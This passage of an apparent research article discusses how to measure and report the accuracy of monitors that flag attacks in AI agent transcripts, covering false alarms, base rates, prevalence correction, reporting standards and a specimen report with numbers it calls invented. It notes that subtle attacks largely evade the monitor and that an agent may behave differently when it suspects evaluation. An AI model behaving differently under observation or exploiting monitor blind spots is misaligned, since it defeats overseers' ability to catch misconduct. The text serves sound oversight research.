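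An outside evaluator could keep the register, which would make it harder for a company to drop embarrassing results. Charnock and colleagues propose embedded assessments, in which independent evaluators work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. These can be expensive. When the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI, their visit grew from two days to six and their AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000. A routine check of inserted cases should cost much less, because the evaluators would already know what to look for.

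### Results for several base rates

Published results should give the counts behind each hit and false-alarm rate, with 95% intervals. They should also give the threshold and the criterion c, so readers can see whether a later change in the hit rate comes from the monitor becoming stricter or looser. The criterion depends on the test cases, so comparisons between monitor versions should use the same transcripts.

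Evaluations should report hit rates at false-alarm rates below the chosen one, to show how much the monitor would still catch if reviewers could handle only fewer alerts, which AUC alone can't show. They should also report precision and the number of alerts per day for base rates from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, because nobody knows the true rate.

All of this requires only arithmetic once the tests are complete. Critics would probably object that readers want one number and that a company will quote the most flattering one. If there has to be a headline result, the best choice is the share of inserted attacks that a person escalated, together with the number of alerts per day. A company could raise that share by flagging more transcripts, but readers would then see the increase in daily alerts.

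### Estimating how common attacks are

A developer may also want to use the alerts to estimate the true rate of attacks. The alert rate is y = Hx + F(1 − x), where x is the base rate. Solving for x gives

x = (y − F) ÷ (H − F)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI judges, using labelled cases to estimate the judge's error rates. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above. The numerator removes the false alarms that would occur if there were no attacks. Dividing by Youden's J, the denominator, scales up the remainder to account for misses. If H equals F, alarms carry no information about attacks and the formula divides by zero, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains.

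In the running example, a million transcripts with 100 attacks give an alert rate of 1.0074%. The correction recovers the right answer if the developer knows H and F exactly:

(0.010074 − 0.01) ÷ (0.75 − 0.01) = 0.0001

The table shows what happens if the developer is slightly wrong about one of them.

| Assumed false-alarm rate | Assumed hit rate | Estimated attacks per million |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00% (correct) | 75% (correct) | 100 |
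| 0.95% | 75% | 775 |
| 1.05% | 75% | −576 |
| 1.00% | 65% | 116 |

An error of 0.05 percentage points in F makes the estimate nearly eight times too high or negative, depending on the error's direction, while an error of ten points in H changes it by 16%. When attacks are rare, almost all the labelling effort should therefore go into honest transcripts. Even so, reducing the standard error to 50 attacks per million would take about 7 million honest transcripts, and reviewers would have to check the 70,000 or so that the monitor flagged. Chance variation in the number of false alarms in the live sample would add more error unless that sample were also very large.

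Published uses of the correction have had the same problems. In *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020) discuss its use in COVID-19 surveys and warn that it often gives negative estimates and treats the test's accuracy as known exactly, which it never is. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one judge's false-alarm rate was based on only three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

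Errors in setting the threshold also make prevalence estimates less accurate. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* simulated tests with a threshold meant to give 0.5% false alarms and a true prevalence of 5%. When the threshold was set directly from a sample of 50, the corrected prevalence estimates were typically off by about 3 percentage points, compared with 1 to 2 points for a sample of 200.

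An interval shows this uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an example in which an AI judge decided whether pairs of comments on scientific papers made similar points. The judge's false-alarm rate came from 3 errors in 94 cases. The researchers resampled the papers 10,000 times, each time drawing new values for the judge's error rates and applying the correction. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval. They also set negative estimates to zero, which is reasonable for a final figure but can hide how little the data show.

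A very low hit rate also makes a monitor's reported rate hard to correct. The judge in *Catching One in Five* (2026) caught only about a fifth of the defect patterns in AI agents that handled transactions. In one case it raised no alarms, so there was nothing to correct. Where it did raise alarms, a reported rate of one defect in ten could correspond to a true rate of 29% to 56%, though this range is only a rough illustration. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when H − F, the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, is small.

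The correction also assumes that the monitor catches real attacks as often as staged ones. If the true hit rate were 41% because most real attacks were subtle, a developer who assumed 75% would estimate only about half the true number of attacks, even if they knew F exactly.

The method is much better suited to common misbehaviour. If 5% of transcripts contained shortcuts and the hit and false-alarm rates were unchanged, believing that F was 0.95% would raise the estimate only from 5% to 5.06%.

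For rare attacks, reviewing some unflagged transcripts is more informative than correcting the alert rate. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends such reviews to estimate misses, and notes that results from a stratified sample, which takes different shares of different groups, need weighting to match the real mix of cases. In the running example, 16 of the 25 missed attacks score just below the threshold, in the 4% of transcripts that would be added to the alerts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. Reviewers would have to read about 6,800 transcripts from that group for a 95% chance of finding a missed attack, compared with 112,000 from all unflagged traffic. If they read one in ten of the group, each attack they found would count as ten. This sampling would rarely find the best-hidden attacks, which score lower still.

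### GovAI's recommendations and medical reporting standards

GovAI recommends that companies with offline monitoring, which reads transcripts after the agent has acted, report four figures:

- the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
- the share of staged attacks that the pipeline sends to human review
- the share of those that reviewers escalate
- the time between an attack and its detection

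Its fifth recommendation is to make staged attacks resemble the real attacks a company might face, because otherwise the figures for human review and escalation mean little.

These recommendations would fill the largest gap in what companies publish, because multiplying the first three figures gives a rough hit rate for the whole process. But none of the five covers false-alarm rates, so a company whose pipeline escalated everything would score 100% on both human review and escalation. The recommendations also don't cover how common attacks were in the reviewers' queue, so a company could meet them with a test enriched with attacks that overstated how well its reviewers do at work.

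Medicine has more detailed rules, such as STARD (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy), a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, the 2015 version covers the definitions of the test and the reference standard, their timing and the flow of patients through the study. *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* argued for a separate AI version because much of the evidence for diagnostic algorithms had appeared without AI-specific guidance. That version, STARD-AI, came out in Nature Medicine in September 2025, according to EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*.

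Several of the 40 items in the STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist would improve reports on monitors. They cover whether researchers chose the cut-off in advance, which software version they used and how they handled indeterminate results, which for a monitor would include refusals. The checklist also covers whether the people who set the reference labels could see the test's results. Reporting this would expose the practice of rechecking labels only where the monitor disagrees with them.

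| Element of the design | GovAI | STARD-AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hits by type of attack | Asks for realistic attacks | Asks for the distribution of severity |
| False alarms | No | Yes, in a full cross-tabulation |
| Threshold fixed in advance | No | Asks whether it was |
| Software version | No | Yes |
| Confidence intervals | No | Yes |
| Share of traffic monitored | Yes | No |
| Escalation by human reviewers | Yes | Asks about users and workflow only |
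| Delay before detection | Yes | No |
| Reviewers tested at several base rates | No | Asks whether the data match intended use |
| Precision at several base rates | No | No |

A checklist makes omissions visible but doesn't prevent them. In one research team's completed copy of the STARD-AI checklist, the rows for sample size, error analysis and registration are blank. Medical standards also assume that a disease doesn't react to the test, but an agent may behave differently when it suspects an evaluation. A standard for monitors would need to address this possibility, along with GovAI's questions about coverage and escalation.

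### A specimen report

The following example shows how the results for the running example's monitor could be reported. **All the numbers are invented.** Ranges in brackets are 95% intervals.

**Monitor and test**

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Version | Model 4.2, prompt 17, frozen before the test |
| Threshold | 82 out of 100, set on 10,000 honest transcripts from January |
| False alarms | 100 of 10,000 honest transcripts from February: 1.0% (0.8% to 1.2%) |
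| Hits, blatant attacks | 95 of 100: 95% (89% to 98%) |
| Hits, subtle attacks | 20 of 100: 20% (13% to 29%) |
| Hit rate if 73% of attacks are blatant | 75% (71% to 79%) |
| Criterion c for that mix | +0.83 |
| Refusals | 12, all counted as alarms |

**Hit rates at stricter thresholds**

| False-alarm rate | Blatant attacks | Subtle attacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (0.2% to 0.4%) | 89% | 11% |
| 0.1% (0.05% to 0.18%) | 82% | 6% |

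**Expected alerts from 100,000 transcripts a day**

The ranges for precision reflect the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate only.

| Base rate of attacks | Alerts per day | Real attacks among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,740 | 750 | 43% (38% to 48%) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,074 | 75 | 7% (6% to 8%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,007 | 7.5 | 0.7% (0.6% to 0.9%) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,001 | 0.75 | 0.07% (0.06% to 0.09%) |
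| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 0.075 | 0.007% (0.006% to 0.009%) |

**Human reviewers at different base rates**

Each condition contained 80 attacks.

| Attacks in the queue | Hits, rate not stated | False alarms, rate not stated | Hits, rate stated | False alarms, rate stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 28% | 89% | 29% |
| 10% | 78% | 24% | 74% | 20% |
| 1% | 70% | 20% | 64% | 13% |

**Attacks inserted into live traffic over one year**

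| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Inserted attacks | 100 |
| Read by the monitor | 92 |
| Flagged | 69 |
| Kept by the filters | 62 |
| Escalated by a reviewer | 43, or 43% of those inserted (33% to 53%) |
| Artificial honest cases escalated | 12 of 60: 20% (11% to 32%) |
| Inserted attacks in the reviewers' queue | 62 of 3,640 transcripts: 1.7% |
| Median delays | 12 minutes to flag, 2 days to review, 3 hours to stop the agent |
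| Check for artificial appearance | A separate group classified 53 of 100 cases correctly (43% to 63%) |

**Estimated rate of real attacks**

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Alert rate without inserted cases | 1.01% |
| Rogan–Gladen estimate | 0.014% (0% to about 0.3%), too imprecise to show whether any attacks occurred |
| Main limits | The mix of blatant and subtle attacks is an assumption, and the test included no attacks spread over several transcripts |
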